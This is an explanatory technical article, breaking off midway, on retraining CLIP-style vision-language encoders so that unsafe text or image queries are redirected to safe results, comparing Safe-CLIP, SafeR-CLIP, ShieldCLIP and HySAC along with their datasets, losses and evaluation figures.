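# Redirecting unsafe queries in vision-language models with concept hierarchies

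## Unsafe queries, shared image-text embeddings and the test data

A vision-language model relates images and text. The best-known kind descends from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP turns each image or sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a picture's vector is close to that of a sentence describing it. This lets people search a picture collection with an ordinary sentence. Developers have since built the same components into image generators and assistants that describe photographs.

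CLIP's training data came from the web and included unsafe material, so a query for violence, nudity or drug use tends to return such material. Operators can block these queries or try to delete the unsafe concepts from the model. A newer approach, redirection, is to retrain the model so that an unsafe query retrieves a safe item with a related meaning. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to map each unsafe input to a safe target, and *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) changes how the training picks those targets. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025), by a team that partly overlaps with Safe-CLIP's, introduces HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), which arranges concepts in a hierarchy with unsafe content below the safe content it resembles.

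### How CLIP finds an image for a sentence

CLIP consists of two networks, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained side by side. The image encoder takes in a picture and puts out a vector. The text encoder takes in a sentence and puts out a vector of the same length. The vector that a model assigns to an input is the input's embedding. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so that only its direction matters, and the similarity of an image v and a text t is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

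cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The value is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

At the start of training these similarities mean nothing. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and fed them to the two encoders in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the training program computes all N² similarities between an image and a text. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N genuine pairs and to lower that of the N² − N false ones. For image i the quantity to make small is

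−log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every text in the batch, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the program distinguishes near misses from hits. The program computes the same quantity for each text against all the images and averages the two. With a batch size of 32,768, each training step set the genuine pairs against more than a billion false ones.

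To set up retrieval, the operator runs every picture in the collection through the image encoder once and stores the vectors. When a query comes in, the text encoder embeds it. The system then computes the cosine similarity between the query vector and every stored vector, and returns the most similar pictures in order. Searching from a picture to captions uses the same calculation.

Nothing in this training procedure refers to safety. The loss falls when a caption about a gun moves towards a photograph of a gun, just as it does for a caption and photograph of a cake. The training data was also broad by design. Radford and colleagues gathered up to 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 search terms, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. A list that long must include terms for weapons and blood. An unsafe sentence therefore gets an accurate embedding, and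 the pictures nearest to it are unsafe if the collection holds any. Because this is retrieval working correctly, a repair has to change either the embeddings or the steps before or after them.

### Where the encoders end up

Changing the embeddings is useful in practice because many other systems use the same encoders, often as fixed parts. Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image generator, encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder. LLaVA, an assistant that describes pictures and answers questions about them, processes those pictures with CLIP's image encoder. CLIP can also classify images without extra training, by embedding a list of category names and choosing the one nearest to the image. Yousaf and colleagues point out that a generator's makers can add safety measures to the generation process, but an unsafe association in the encoder persists across every task that uses the encoder.

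A correction to an encoder also carries over to the systems that use it. Poppi and colleagues put the retrained Safe-CLIP encoders into Stable Diffusion and LLaVA without having to retrain either system. On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that users had written for image generators, the new text encoder reduced Stable Diffusion's rate of unsafe images from 35.7% to 22.2%. On real photographs of nudity, the new image encoder reduced LLaVA's share of unsafe descriptions from 62.6% to 26.7%.

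Stable Diffusion and LLaVA learned to work with the original encoder's vectors, so a replacement encoder fits only if it leaves the vectors for safe inputs roughly where they were. Safe-CLIP's training includes terms to keep them there. HySAC moves all embeddings into hyperbolic space, which has a different geometry, and according to its paper, Stable Diffusion would need adapting before it could use them.

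### One unsafe query, four responses

Yousaf and colleagues give the example query "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child". A picture search that runs on plain CLIP would probably return such a picture first if its collection contained one. An operator who wants to prevent this has four broad options.

Refusal means detecting an unsafe query and returning no result. The system checks each query with a word list or a trained classifier before the search begins. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) names Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai among the commercial image services that already filter content as a first line of defence.

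Rewriting also begins with detection. The system works out which words made the sentence look harmful, deletes or replaces them, and passes the new sentence on. Maljkovic and colleagues built a system of this type. In the example, it would have to change more than the noun, because replacing "gun" with "toy" but keeping "deadly looking" would still produce an odd query. If the rewriting succeeds, the search runs on a harmless sentence about a child and a table.

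Removal is meant to delete or suppress the unsafe concept in the model without supplying a safe replacement. Developers can filter unsafe material out of the data before training, or find the weights that respond to unsafe content and suppress them afterwards. A model without any concept of a gun would still process the query, but the position of the embedding would presumably depend on the table and the child, and nobody would have chosen it in advance.

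With redirection, the designer does choose. The method of Yousaf and colleagues would steer this query towards "A kid sitting at a table with some food", the closest safe caption it finds, so the user would see a picture with a child and a table but no gun. The standard dataset instead pairs the query with a cake beside some fruit, the kind of mismatch SafeR-CLIP is meant to fix.

The designs redirect unsafe queries at different stages. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP use fixed redirection, in which the retrained encoder maps the unsafe sentence to a safe place and the search proceeds as usual. HySAC's encoder leaves the unsafe sentence in an unsafe region. A second step at query time, called traversal, then moves the embedding towards the origin, the reference point of the space, until its nearest neighbours are safe. An operator could leave this step out.

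The literature uses these words inconsistently. Safe-CLIP's subtitle refers to "removing" unsafe concepts, and Poppi and colleagues class Safe-CLIP as "unlearning" and present their own method, HySAC, as an alternative. Yet Safe-CLIP is redirection in the sense above, because it gives every unsafe training example a specific safe target.

### ViSU

Training or testing a redirecting encoder requires knowing where each unsafe query should go. No dataset supplied this, so Poppi and colleagues built ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe) for Safe-CLIP. It contains about 165,000 sets of four items: a safe image, its safe caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. (Yousaf and colleagues put the count at 169,000.) Another 5,000 sets are used for validation and 5,000 for testing.

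The safe half comes from COCO, a long-established collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. The unsafe half is synthetic. A language model adapted for the purpose rewrote each safe caption into an unsafe one that kept the scene as far as possible, and an image generator then made a picture to match. For each caption the researchers requested one category at random from a list of twenty, so that none would dominate:

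- hate, harassment, humiliation, abuse, cruelty, brutality
- violence, suffering, harm, suicide, blood, bodily fluids
- sexual content, nudity, obscene gestures
- illegal activity, drug use, theft, vandalism, weapons

"Unsafe" in this literature means content in these categories. The definition is broad and based on subject matter, so both a news photograph of a wounded soldier and gratuitous gore would count as unsafe.

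GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, classified 79.1% of the sentences in the unsafe half as unsafe, compared with 13.9% of the I2P prompts. Poppi and colleagues also asked 20 people to review 1,000 of the sets. The reviewers judged 89.6% of the unsafe texts and 73.2% of the unsafe images to be unsafe, and they found the unsafe text coherent with its safe counterpart in 82.8% of cases. So some of the "unsafe" queries in the test set are harmless, as are about a quarter of the images that a safe system is supposed to avoid.

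A second weakness is that every safe image is a photograph and every unsafe one is synthetic, so an encoder could in principle learn to separate them by their look rather than their content. The Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and HySAC teams also tested on real unsafe photographs, which offers some protection against this.

These weaknesses matter because nearly all work in the field depends on this dataset. Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and HySAC all train on ViSU and report their main results on its test set. Maljkovic and colleagues also test their detector, which uses HySAC's text encoder, on ViSU. A flaw in ViSU is likely to affect all four, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it would be if they used different datasets.

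The dataset's makers release only the text, and only to verified researchers who request it and commit to using it for research. Other groups therefore have to produce their own images from the unsafe captions, which may be why papers report slightly different scores for the same unmodified CLIP.

### Measuring whether a query reached the right place

The standard measure of retrieval is recall at k, the share of queries whose correct item appears among the first k results. In ordinary retrieval, the correct item for a caption is the photograph it describes. To measure redirection, researchers use unsafe-to-safe recall. They search the safe and unsafe images together using an unsafe caption, and count the query as a success only if the safe image from the same set of four appears in the first k results. They also run the test with unsafe images as queries and their safe captions as the correct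 results.

Suppose someone submits five unsafe captions, and their safe partners rank 1st, 2nd, 7th, 12th and 300th. One of the five ranks first, so unsafe-to-safe recall at 1 is 20%. Three are in the first ten, so recall at 10 is 60%, and four are in the first 20, so recall at 20 is 80%. The ViSU test pool holds 10,000 images, half of them safe, so random guessing would give a recall at 1 of 0.01%.

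Low unsafe-to-safe recall does not by itself show that a system returns unsafe results. In the second of those queries, the safe partner came second, and the score is the same whether the top result was a violent picture or a different harmless photograph that would have served the user equally well. Harmless photographs must outrank the safe partner fairly often, because COCO is full of near-duplicates (children at tables, people on surfboards).

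Another measure is how often the first result is safe, whatever it shows. This has the opposite fault, because a search engine that answered every query with the same photograph of a beach would score 100%. The score also depends heavily on the mix of images in the pool. In the HySAC tests on real photographs, Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 unsafe images from a given source with 10,000 safe ones from LAION-400M, a large web-scraped dataset. A random pick from that pool is safe 91% of the time. Given unsafe captions and a pool that included nude photographs from a source called NudeNet, plain CLIP returned a safe image 78.2% of the time, which is worse than chance.

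The figure also varies between papers. When plain CLIP is given text queries and the pool includes NudeNet photographs, the first result is unsafe for 21.8% of queries in the HySAC tests, 57.1% in the Safe-CLIP tests and 99.6% in the tests by Yousaf and colleagues, who say they followed the Safe-CLIP procedure. Part of the spread arises because the Safe-CLIP team used only captions about nudity and sex for this source, whereas the HySAC team used captions from the whole test set. The jump to 99.6% is harder to explain. The share of safe results is therefore comparable within a single paper but hardly at all between papers. It also doesn't show whether the results are relevant. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test relevance on real photographs, because no dataset pairs real unsafe images with safe alternatives.

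Unsafe-to-safe recall on ViSU is steadier. Plain CLIP scores 2.0% at k = 1 when the query is an unsafe caption and about 4.5% when it is an unsafe image. Yousaf and colleagues obtained 2.8% and 5.5%. In most of the other cases, CLIP ranks the paired unsafe item first, as its training would lead one to expect. It does so for 68.4% of the unsafe captions and 67.1% of the unsafe images. The safe partner is in the top ten for 24.8% of the unsafe captions and 32.9% of the unsafe images, so for many queries redirection only has to move up an item that already ranks high.

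Training on cleaner data does not achieve this. A CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a web dataset whose compilers filtered out unsafe content, scores 1.6% from text. Yousaf and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on only the safe half of ViSU. This raised its ordinary text-to-image recall at 1 from 36.8% to 54.5%, but its unsafe-to-safe recall from text fell from 2.8% to 2.0%.

Those ordinary scores are also a guide to how well a redirected query could do. Even when the caption is safe and the pool contains only safe photographs, plain CLIP ranks the right photograph first little more than a third of the time. A redirected query starts from the wrong caption and searches twice as many images, so it is unlikely to do much better.

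## Redirection trained into the weights: Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP

Fixed redirection needs no detector, threshold or extra step at query time. A classifier that screens queries is separate code, so anyone who runs the system on their own machine can delete the lines that call it. Poppi and colleagues argue that Safe-CLIP offers a better guarantee than a classifier on the output or a change to the image-generation process, because nobody can turn Safe-CLIP off by editing the code that runs at prediction time.

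How much protection this gives depends on whether users can get the original weights. Safe-CLIP's training uses low-rank adaptation, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each layer. The developer can then add the corrections to the weights and release only the result, from which a recipient can't easily recover the originals. This protects little in CLIP's case, because OpenAI published the original weights and a determined user can load those instead. It would protect more if a company retrained its own encoder before releasing it, which is how Poppi and colleagues suggest using the method. Users of a hosted search engine can't change its code, so a classifier would be just as hard for them to remove.

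Fixed redirection also avoids a yes-or-no decision. An encoder that slightly shifts an innocent query should still return something close to what the user asked for, whereas a detector that wrongly flags the query blocks the whole answer.

The other practical argument is compatibility with existing systems, and Poppi and colleagues build it into their definition of the goal. Let T₀ be CLIP's original text encoder, T the retrained one, t* an unsafe sentence, and c an imaginary cleaning function that deletes everything unsafe from a sentence. They want

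T(t*) ≈ T(c(t*)) ≈ T₀(c(t*))

where ≈ means high cosine similarity. The left half requires the new encoder to treat the unsafe sentence like its cleaned version. The right half requires it to put the cleaned version where the old encoder put it. The same condition applies to images.

Safe-CLIP depends on the model having already learned the unsafe concepts it is retrained to ignore, although Poppi and colleagues describe the method as removing them. They write that the retraining would not work on a model that had never been trained on unsafe content, and they advise against filtering all such content out of the original training data.

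### Safe-CLIP's four losses

No cleaning function exists, so training uses ViSU's safe captions and photographs in place of its output. Training starts with two copies of CLIP. One stays frozen, with text encoder T₀ and image encoder V₀. Training updates the other copy's encoders, T and V. Each example i contains a safe caption tᵢ, its photograph vᵢ, an unsafe caption tᵢ* and an unsafe image vᵢ*.

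Cross-modal redirection pulls each unsafe caption towards the safe photograph from the same set:

−log [ exp(cos(T(tᵢ*), V₀(vᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(T(tᵢ*), V₀(vⱼ))/τ) ]

This is CLIP's training loss with the unsafe caption in place of the safe one. It falls when the unsafe caption is closer to its assigned photograph than to the other safe photographs in the batch. A mirrored term pulls unsafe images towards safe captions. The program also computes both terms in the reverse direction, comparing each safe item with all the unsafe ones.

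Same-type redirection pulls unsafe text towards safe text and unsafe images towards safe images:

−[ cos(T(tᵢ*), T₀(tᵢ)) + cos(V(vᵢ*), V₀(vᵢ)) ]

The other examples in the batch have no effect here. The targets come from the frozen copy, so they can't move toward the unsafe embeddings during training.

Training on these two losses alone would ruin the encoders for ordinary use, since nothing would hold the safe embeddings in place. Poppi and colleagues therefore add a preservation loss that ties each safe embedding to its original position:

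−[ cos(T(tᵢ), T₀(tᵢ)) + cos(V(vᵢ), V₀(vᵢ)) ]

Cross-modal preservation keeps safe captions matched to their own photographs, and apart from the frozen encoder it is CLIP's original training objective:

−log [ exp(cos(T(tᵢ), V₀(vᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(T(tᵢ), V₀(vⱼ))/τ) ]

Again a mirrored term covers the images. The program minimises a weighted sum of all four losses, in batches of 128.

In these formulas, the losses for an unsafe caption don't include the unsafe picture that matches it. The loss falls when the gun sentence moves closer to a safe photograph, but moving the sentence away from the picture of the gun doesn't by itself lower any term.

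### How far Safe-CLIP gets on ViSU

Poppi and colleagues tested the full model and two partial versions on ViSU's 5,000 test sets. One partial version leaves out both redirection losses, and the other leaves out both plain cosine losses (same-type redirection and the preservation loss that keeps safe embeddings close to their old positions). All figures are recall in percent.

| Model | Safe image to its caption, at 1 | Unsafe caption to safe image, at 1 | Same, at 10 | Unsafe image to safe caption, at 1 | Same, at 10 |
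|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.8 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 4.5 | 32.9 |
| No redirection losses | 48.1 | 1.6 | 30.4 | 6.1 | 35.2 |
| No cosine losses | 41.5 | 8.2 | 46.0 | 13.7 | 60.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 45.3 | 8.0 | 46.9 | 19.1 | 62.9 |

The redirection losses clearly cause the redirection, since recall at 1 stays near CLIP's level without them. On this model, the cosine losses help when the query is an image but make no difference when it is a caption. On OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger model of the same type, they raise recall at 1 for unsafe caption queries from 8.1% to 13.6%. The experiment removes both cosine losses together, so it can't separate their effects.

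Safe-CLIP scores better on safe queries because ViSU's safe half is COCO, and training on COCO captions helps a model with COCO photographs. The gain doesn't show that safety training improves an encoder in general. Redirection itself lowers the score by about three points, since the version without it scores higher still. On OpenCLIP, which had less to gain from training on COCO, the same score fell from 49.8% to 48.1%.

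Safe-CLIP's recall of 8.0% is four times CLIP's, but the paired safe photograph still fails to come first for 92% of unsafe captions. Not all of these failures put a harmful result first. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), a successor by five of Safe-CLIP's six authors, reports how often the first result was harmful. With unsafe captions from ViSU as queries, it was harmful 90.9% of the time for CLIP and 51.4% for Safe-CLIP. With unsafe images as queries, the figures were 90.5% and 57.7%.

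The losses may explain why. They move unsafe images as well as unsafe captions, and they train each unsafe image toward the position of its safe partner. If training succeeded completely, the picture of the gun and the safe photograph would end up in the same place. A query that landed there would match both equally well, so the search would choose between them roughly at random. The figure of 51.4% fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since incomplete training could produce the same number. An operator could in principle avoid this overlap by retraining only the text encoder and indexing the stored pictures with the original image encoder, where unsafe pictures keep their old positions.

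### Safe-CLIP inside Stable Diffusion and LLaVA

Safe-CLIP does better in image generation, which doesn't rely on retrieving stored pictures. Poppi and colleagues swapped its text encoder into Stable Diffusion v1.4, generated five images for each prompt and checked them with two classifiers: NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which covers a broader range of unsafe content. The rate of unsafe images fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU's unsafe captions, a much larger drop than on the I2P prompts (35.7% to 22.2%).

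The gap has at least two likely causes. The same language model wrote the ViSU training and test captions, so the test captions resemble the text the encoder was trained on. GPT-3.5 also classified few of the I2P prompts as unsafe based on their text, and a text encoder has little to redirect in a prompt with no unsafe wording, even if the generator tends to produce an unsafe image from it.

This also affects the comparison with Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers image generation away from unsafe content. At its strongest setting, it produced a smaller share of unsafe images than Safe-CLIP on I2P (13.5% versus 22.2%) but a larger share on ViSU (5.6% versus 3.6%). Combining the two on Stable Diffusion v1.4 gave rates of 13.0% on I2P and 1.8% on ViSU. On Stable Diffusion v2.0, however, adding Safe-CLIP to the strongest setting raised the I2P rate from 12.4% to 16.6%, which Poppi and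 colleagues attribute to a conflict between the strong guidance and the altered embeddings.

Using the new image encoder in LLaVA also reduced the rate of unsafe descriptions from 22.2% to 11.7% for SMID, a research collection of pictures of harm, discrimination and similar subjects. Newer versions of LLaVA improved more. With LLaVA 1.6, the rate for nude photographs fell from 66.4% to 10.0%, while with the original LLaVA it fell only to 26.7%.

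Poppi and colleagues say that Safe-CLIP is not guaranteed to work, and they show examples of Stable Diffusion producing unsafe images with the new encoder. They expected a larger and more varied dataset to help.

### Poor targets and false negatives

Yousaf and colleagues think the trouble lies in the way Safe-CLIP uses its data, and they make two objections.

One problem is that some ViSU pairs have little in common. The dataset pairs the gun sentence with a cake, a man stealing from a cash register with a snowboarder in mid-air, and people hanging from a bridge with street signs on a pole. This is probably because the categories were chosen at random, and there is no natural way to put theft into a snowboarding event. Training on these pairs teaches the encoder to map robbery to snowboarding.

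It is uncertain how common such mismatches are. Judging by its reviewers' verdicts, about one pair in six in ViSU is mismatched. Yousaf and colleagues measured the similarity between paired captions with JINA-CLIP, a separate model. The average was 0.62 in ViSU and 0.81 in NSFWCaps, a smaller test set that they built to have closer pairs. An average doesn't show how many pairs are mismatched, but both measurements suggest that ViSU has a non-trivial share of them.

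The other objection is that Safe-CLIP's cross-modal redirection treats every other safe photograph in the batch as a wrong answer, which would be a problem even if every pair were good. If the batch includes a photograph of a child at a table, training pushes the gun sentence away from it, although it would be an excellent replacement. Such a photograph is a false negative, meaning an acceptable match that the loss penalizes. Yousaf and colleagues blame these false negatives for much of the general ability that CLIP loses in Safe-CLIP's training.

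### SafeR-CLIP's changes

SafeR-CLIP keeps both of Safe-CLIP's preservation losses and changes the redirection in three ways.

Before training begins, a program chooses a new safe target for each unsafe caption. It computes the cosine similarity between the unsafe caption tᵢ* and every safe caption in the dataset, using the frozen text encoder, and keeps the most similar one:

t̂ᵢ = the safe caption tⱼ with the highest cos(T₀(tᵢ*), T₀(tⱼ))

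The photograph paired with this caption, v̂ᵢ, becomes the target for images. For the gun sentence, the rule picks the caption about a child with some food. The search runs once, so it adds no computation to each training step.

Neither Safe-CLIP nor SafeR-CLIP learns an explicit hierarchy. Safe-CLIP takes its safe targets from the dataset's pairs, and SafeR-CLIP finds them by similarity search. Both use the same kind of embedding space as the original CLIP, where the child with food may be close to the child with the gun, but the space doesn't encode whether one is a more general case of the other.

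The next change replaces the whole batch of wrong answers with a single one, the unsafe picture that matches the unsafe caption. For the text encoder the loss is

log [ 1 + exp( cos(T(tᵢ*), V₀(vᵢ*)) − cos(T(tᵢ*), V₀(v̂ᵢ)) ) ]

and a mirrored version serves the image encoder. The loss falls when the unsafe caption moves away from its unsafe picture, towards the safe photograph, or both. This fills the gap in Safe-CLIP's formulas.

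To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the gun sentence has a similarity of 0.30 to its own unsafe picture, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to the safe photographs of the child with food, the cake and a surfer. The three safe photographs are in one batch, and the temperature τ is 0.05.

Safe-CLIP treats the cake as the right answer. Dividing the similarities by 0.05 and taking exponentials gives 7.39 for the cake, 54.60 for the child and 2.72 for the surfer. The cake's share of the total is 7.39/64.71, or 11.4%, so the loss is −log 0.114 = 2.17. The unsafe picture doesn't enter the calculation. Training pushes each wrong photograph away in proportion to its share, so the child, which is the best replacement in the batch, receives about 95% of that push.

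Under SafeR-CLIP, the child is the target and the unsafe picture is the only wrong answer, so the cake and the surfer do not affect the loss. The loss is log(1 + e^(0.30 − 0.20)) = 0.74. If training lowers the similarity to the unsafe picture to 0.15 and raises the similarity to the child to 0.35, the loss falls to log(1 + e^(0.15 − 0.35)) = 0.60.

The last change is to the order of training. A program sorts the pairs into easy, medium and hard by the similarity of their captions, with the most similar counting as easy. The first of nine passes through the data uses only easy pairs, the second adds the medium ones, and the remaining seven use all the pairs. Starting with small movements of the embeddings is meant to reduce the damage that larger movements do later.

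### Which change produces the gain

On ViSU, SafeR-CLIP raised unsafe-to-safe recall at 1 from Safe-CLIP's 14.5% to 27.9% for unsafe captions, and from 23.8% to 24.6% for unsafe images. The comparison is fair because Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP with the same settings as SafeR-CLIP and their own copies of the unsafe images. The retrained Safe-CLIP also scored well above the 8.0% and 19.1% reported in its original publication. The change in settings and image copies alone therefore added 6.5 points on captions, about half as much as SafeR-CLIP's whole improvement, so scores from different papers should be compared with caution.

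Yousaf and colleagues added their changes one at a time. The single-negative loss raised recall from unsafe captions from 14.5% to 28.0% but lowered recall from unsafe images from 23.8% to 22.1%. The nearest-caption rule then raised image recall to 25.0% and left caption recall unchanged. The easy-to-hard order improved neither, and helped only with CLIP's general ability to classify images, which the other two changes also improved.

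Judging by these numbers, the mismatched pairs seem to have almost no effect on redirection from text, which is odd given how bad some of them are. This is at least partly because the test counts only the original partner as a success. A model that sends the gun sentence to the child with food, as intended under the nearest-caption rule, fails on that item, so the test understates the rule's benefit. On the better-matched NSFWCaps set, SafeR-CLIP's lead over Safe-CLIP is much wider.

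Other variants support the rule indirectly. When Yousaf and colleagues used the nearest caption only in the cross-modal losses and left the same-type losses aimed at the original partners, recall from unsafe images fell from 24.6% to 18.7%, evidently because each image was pulled towards two different targets. Averaging the two nearest safe captions was also worse than using only the closest, with recall of 26.6% from captions and 21.6% from images, and averaging three was worse still. A single well-chosen target works better than an average, even though SafeR-CLIP is motivated by the observation that an unsafe sentence has several good replacements.

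SafeR-CLIP's advantage in retrieval largely disappears in image generation. With its text encoder, Stable Diffusion produced unsafe images for 16.0% of I2P prompts, compared with 16.1% for the retrained Safe-CLIP. On ViSU's captions the rates were 4.3% and 4.4%. The image encoder did keep its advantage in LLaVA, where the rate of unsafe descriptions of nude photographs fell from 31.5% with Safe-CLIP to 25.4%. Yousaf and colleagues also retrained SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training loss, and put it into the newer LLaVA-OneVision, where the rate fell from 19.6% to 9.4%.

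### ShieldCLIP: redirecting only the unsafe half

Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP both treat everything in ViSU's generated half as unsafe. ShieldCLIP, which appeared in September 2026, drops that assumption. Poppi and colleagues give the example of an unsafe caption about fraud, from which an image generator may produce an ordinary office scene. The older methods would still pull that safe image towards some other safe photograph. Conversely, a harmless caption about an operating room can lead to a disturbing surgical image.

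To measure this they built ViSUv2, with 195,000 sets of four items, and labelled each generated caption and image separately. Both were unsafe in only 52.3% of the sets. In 30.5% only the caption was unsafe, in 8.4% only the image was, and in 8.8% neither was. So in 47.7% of the sets, an encoder would learn to move at least one harmless item. The exact shares are uncertain because the labels come from automatic classifiers, and people who checked 1,000 pairs agreed with them on 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. Still, a substantial number of harmless items is plausible, given what the reviewers of the original ViSU found.

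ViSUv2 also addresses mismatches like the snowboarding robbers when the data is made, whereas SafeR-CLIP repairs them afterwards. The program that wrote the unsafe captions drew one of the 50 concepts most similar to the safe caption from a list of 578, instead of drawing a category at random.

ShieldCLIP's training then treats each caption or image according to its own label. A safe one stays at its original CLIP position, even if a machine generated it. An unsafe one moves towards its real, safe counterpart. If only one item in a caption-image pair is unsafe, an extra loss pulls it towards the safe one, which stays frozen. If both are unsafe, another loss keeps them matched to each other as they move.

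Since the dataset and the method changed together, Poppi and colleagues trained each method on each dataset to separate their effects. The table shows the percentage of results that were harmful, so lower is better.

| Method | Training data | First result for unsafe ViSU captions | First result for unsafe ViSU images | Stable Diffusion on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | ViSU | 51.4 | 57.7 | 21.8 |
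| ShieldCLIP | ViSU, with added labels | 34.0 | 21.0 | 7.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | ViSUv2 | 46.9 | 59.9 | 8.1 |
| ShieldCLIP | ViSUv2 | 14.4 | 22.6 | 3.5 |

For image generation, either change alone brings most of the improvement. For retrieval on ViSU, the separate labels and new losses matter much more than the new data, especially when the query is an image. Safe-CLIP does better in one comparison. On ViSUv2's test images, the version trained on ViSUv2 returned a harmful caption first for 15.2% of queries, compared with 20.8% for ShieldCLIP.

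SafeR-CLIP falls between the two on unsafe ViSU captions, with 37.1% harmful first results, and beats ShieldCLIP on unsafe ViSU images, with 17.7% against 22.6%. ShieldCLIP's lead is clearer in image generation, with 3.5% on I2P against 16.8% for SafeR-CLIP in the same test, although DES, a method that retrains only the text encoder, came close at 3.9%. The classifiers that scored these images had also labelled the images in ViSUv2, so Poppi and colleagues repeated the test with LlavaGuard, a classifier not used for the labelling. The order was the same, with 1.8% for ShieldCLIP, 2.1% for DES and 8.7% for SafeR-CLIP.

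An encoder can return few harmful results because it no longer works, as happened in one of ShieldCLIP's own experiments. Poppi and colleagues trained a version with only cosine losses. It returned no harmful images for unsafe captions, but it returned a harmful caption for every unsafe image, and Stable Diffusion's pictures deteriorated badly when they were generated with its text encoder.

A blind comparison by twenty people provides some evidence on the relevance of generated images. They compared ShieldCLIP's images with those of Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, using 400 pairs for each. With ties split evenly, they preferred ShieldCLIP's images for safety in about 88% of comparisons with each model. Asked which image kept more of the prompt's meaning while remaining safe, they chose ShieldCLIP's in 76.5% of comparisons with Safe-CLIP and 73.8% with SafeR-CLIP.

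Developers still choose how strongly to redirect. With more weight on preservation, ShieldCLIP ranked a harmful image first for 18.9% of ViSUv2's unsafe captions. The rate fell to 3.5% with the released setting and 1.5% with the strongest redirection, but the quality of ordinary generated pictures declined at each step.

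## Placing unsafe content below safe content in a hierarchy: HySAC

HySAC lets the operator decide how to handle an unsafe query when it arrives. Its encoder keeps unsafe content in a separate region, so the operator can redirect the query to a safe result, answer it as asked, or block it. With fixed redirection, developers set the strength of redirection when they train the encoder, and the same setting applies to every user and query.

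Poppi and colleagues call this approach "awareness", in contrast to the "unlearning" of Safe-CLIP. They argue that an encoder loses much of its ability to tell safe from unsafe if it treats the gun sentence like a harmless one. If the encoder still represents unsafe content, an operator can use the same embedding both to recognise an unsafe query and to find a safe answer. They also expect biases and training faults to be easier to spot in such a model, and they want organisations to be able to set limits that fit their own laws and customs.

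The argument is strongest for stored pictures. Safe-CLIP is trained to move each unsafe picture's embedding towards that of its safe partner, so a redirected query may match either one. HySAC is trained to keep the two apart so that the search can favour the safe one.

The advantage is smaller for queries, because an operator of Safe-CLIP could screen them with a separate classifier and so know which were unsafe. HySAC also lacks the protection that Safe-CLIP's designers valued most, because anyone who runs it on their own machine can skip traversal. Poppi and colleagues reply that people can misuse any vision-language model, including ordinary CLIP.

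### A space with a centre

HySAC uses distance from a central point to represent both how general and how safe a concept is. CLIP's embeddings can't do this, because they all have length one.

HySAC's space is hyperbolic, so the room available grows exponentially with distance from any point. The number of concepts at each level of a tree can also grow exponentially with depth. If every concept has three subconcepts, the tenth level down holds 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 concepts. On a flat plane, a circle of radius 10 is only about 63 units around, so that many concepts would be crowded together. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, a circle of the same radius is about 69,000 units around, which leaves more than one unit for each concept.

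To calculate with such a space, Poppi and colleagues use the Lorentz model, which has fewer numerical problems than the main alternative, the Poincaré ball. A point p has ordinary coordinates, written p̃ as a group, and one extra coordinate p₀ that depends on them:

p₀ = √(1/c + ‖p̃‖²)

The positive number c sets how strongly the space curves. The curvature is −c, but researchers often call c the curvature, and "curvature 1" below means c = 1.

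We can draw this space with only two ordinary coordinates. If they mark a spot on the floor and p₀ is the point's height above that spot, the points form a round bowl. Its lowest point, the origin, is at height 1/√c above the middle of the floor, and its sides gradually straighten to a slope of 45 degrees. General concepts belong near the bottom of the bowl and specific ones higher up its sides. HySAC uses several hundred ordinary coordinates instead of two.

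The distance between two points on the bowl is

d(p, q) = (1/√c) · arcosh(−c⟨p, q⟩), where ⟨p, q⟩ = p̃ · q̃ − p₀q₀

For two points in the same direction from the origin, this is simply the difference between their distances from it.

CLIP's encoders produce flat vectors, so something has to place them on the bowl. HySAC takes this step, the exponential map, from MERU, a model that Desai, Nickel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*. Picture a flat sheet that touches the bowl at its lowest point, with the encoder's vector v as an arrow drawn on the sheet from there. The map follows the arrow's direction up the side of the bowl and stops after exactly the arrow's length. In coordinates:

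p̃ = v · sinh(√c‖v‖) / (√c‖v‖)

At curvature 1, a vector of length 0.5 maps to a point whose ordinary coordinates have length 0.521 and whose height is 1.128. This point is at distance 0.5 from the origin. The mapping keeps the vector's direction and uses its length, which CLIP discards, as the distance from the origin.

Because sinh grows exponentially, the map would turn long vectors into enormous coordinates. A typical CLIP-style vector with 512 entries has a length of about 23 before training, which would become a number in the billions. Desai and colleagues therefore multiply the vectors by a learned factor that starts at 1/√512, which brings the typical length down to one, and HySAC does the same.

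### Entailment cones

One concept entails another if the second is a case of the first, as "dog" entails every picture of a dog. Ordinary distance can't express this one-way relation, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A.

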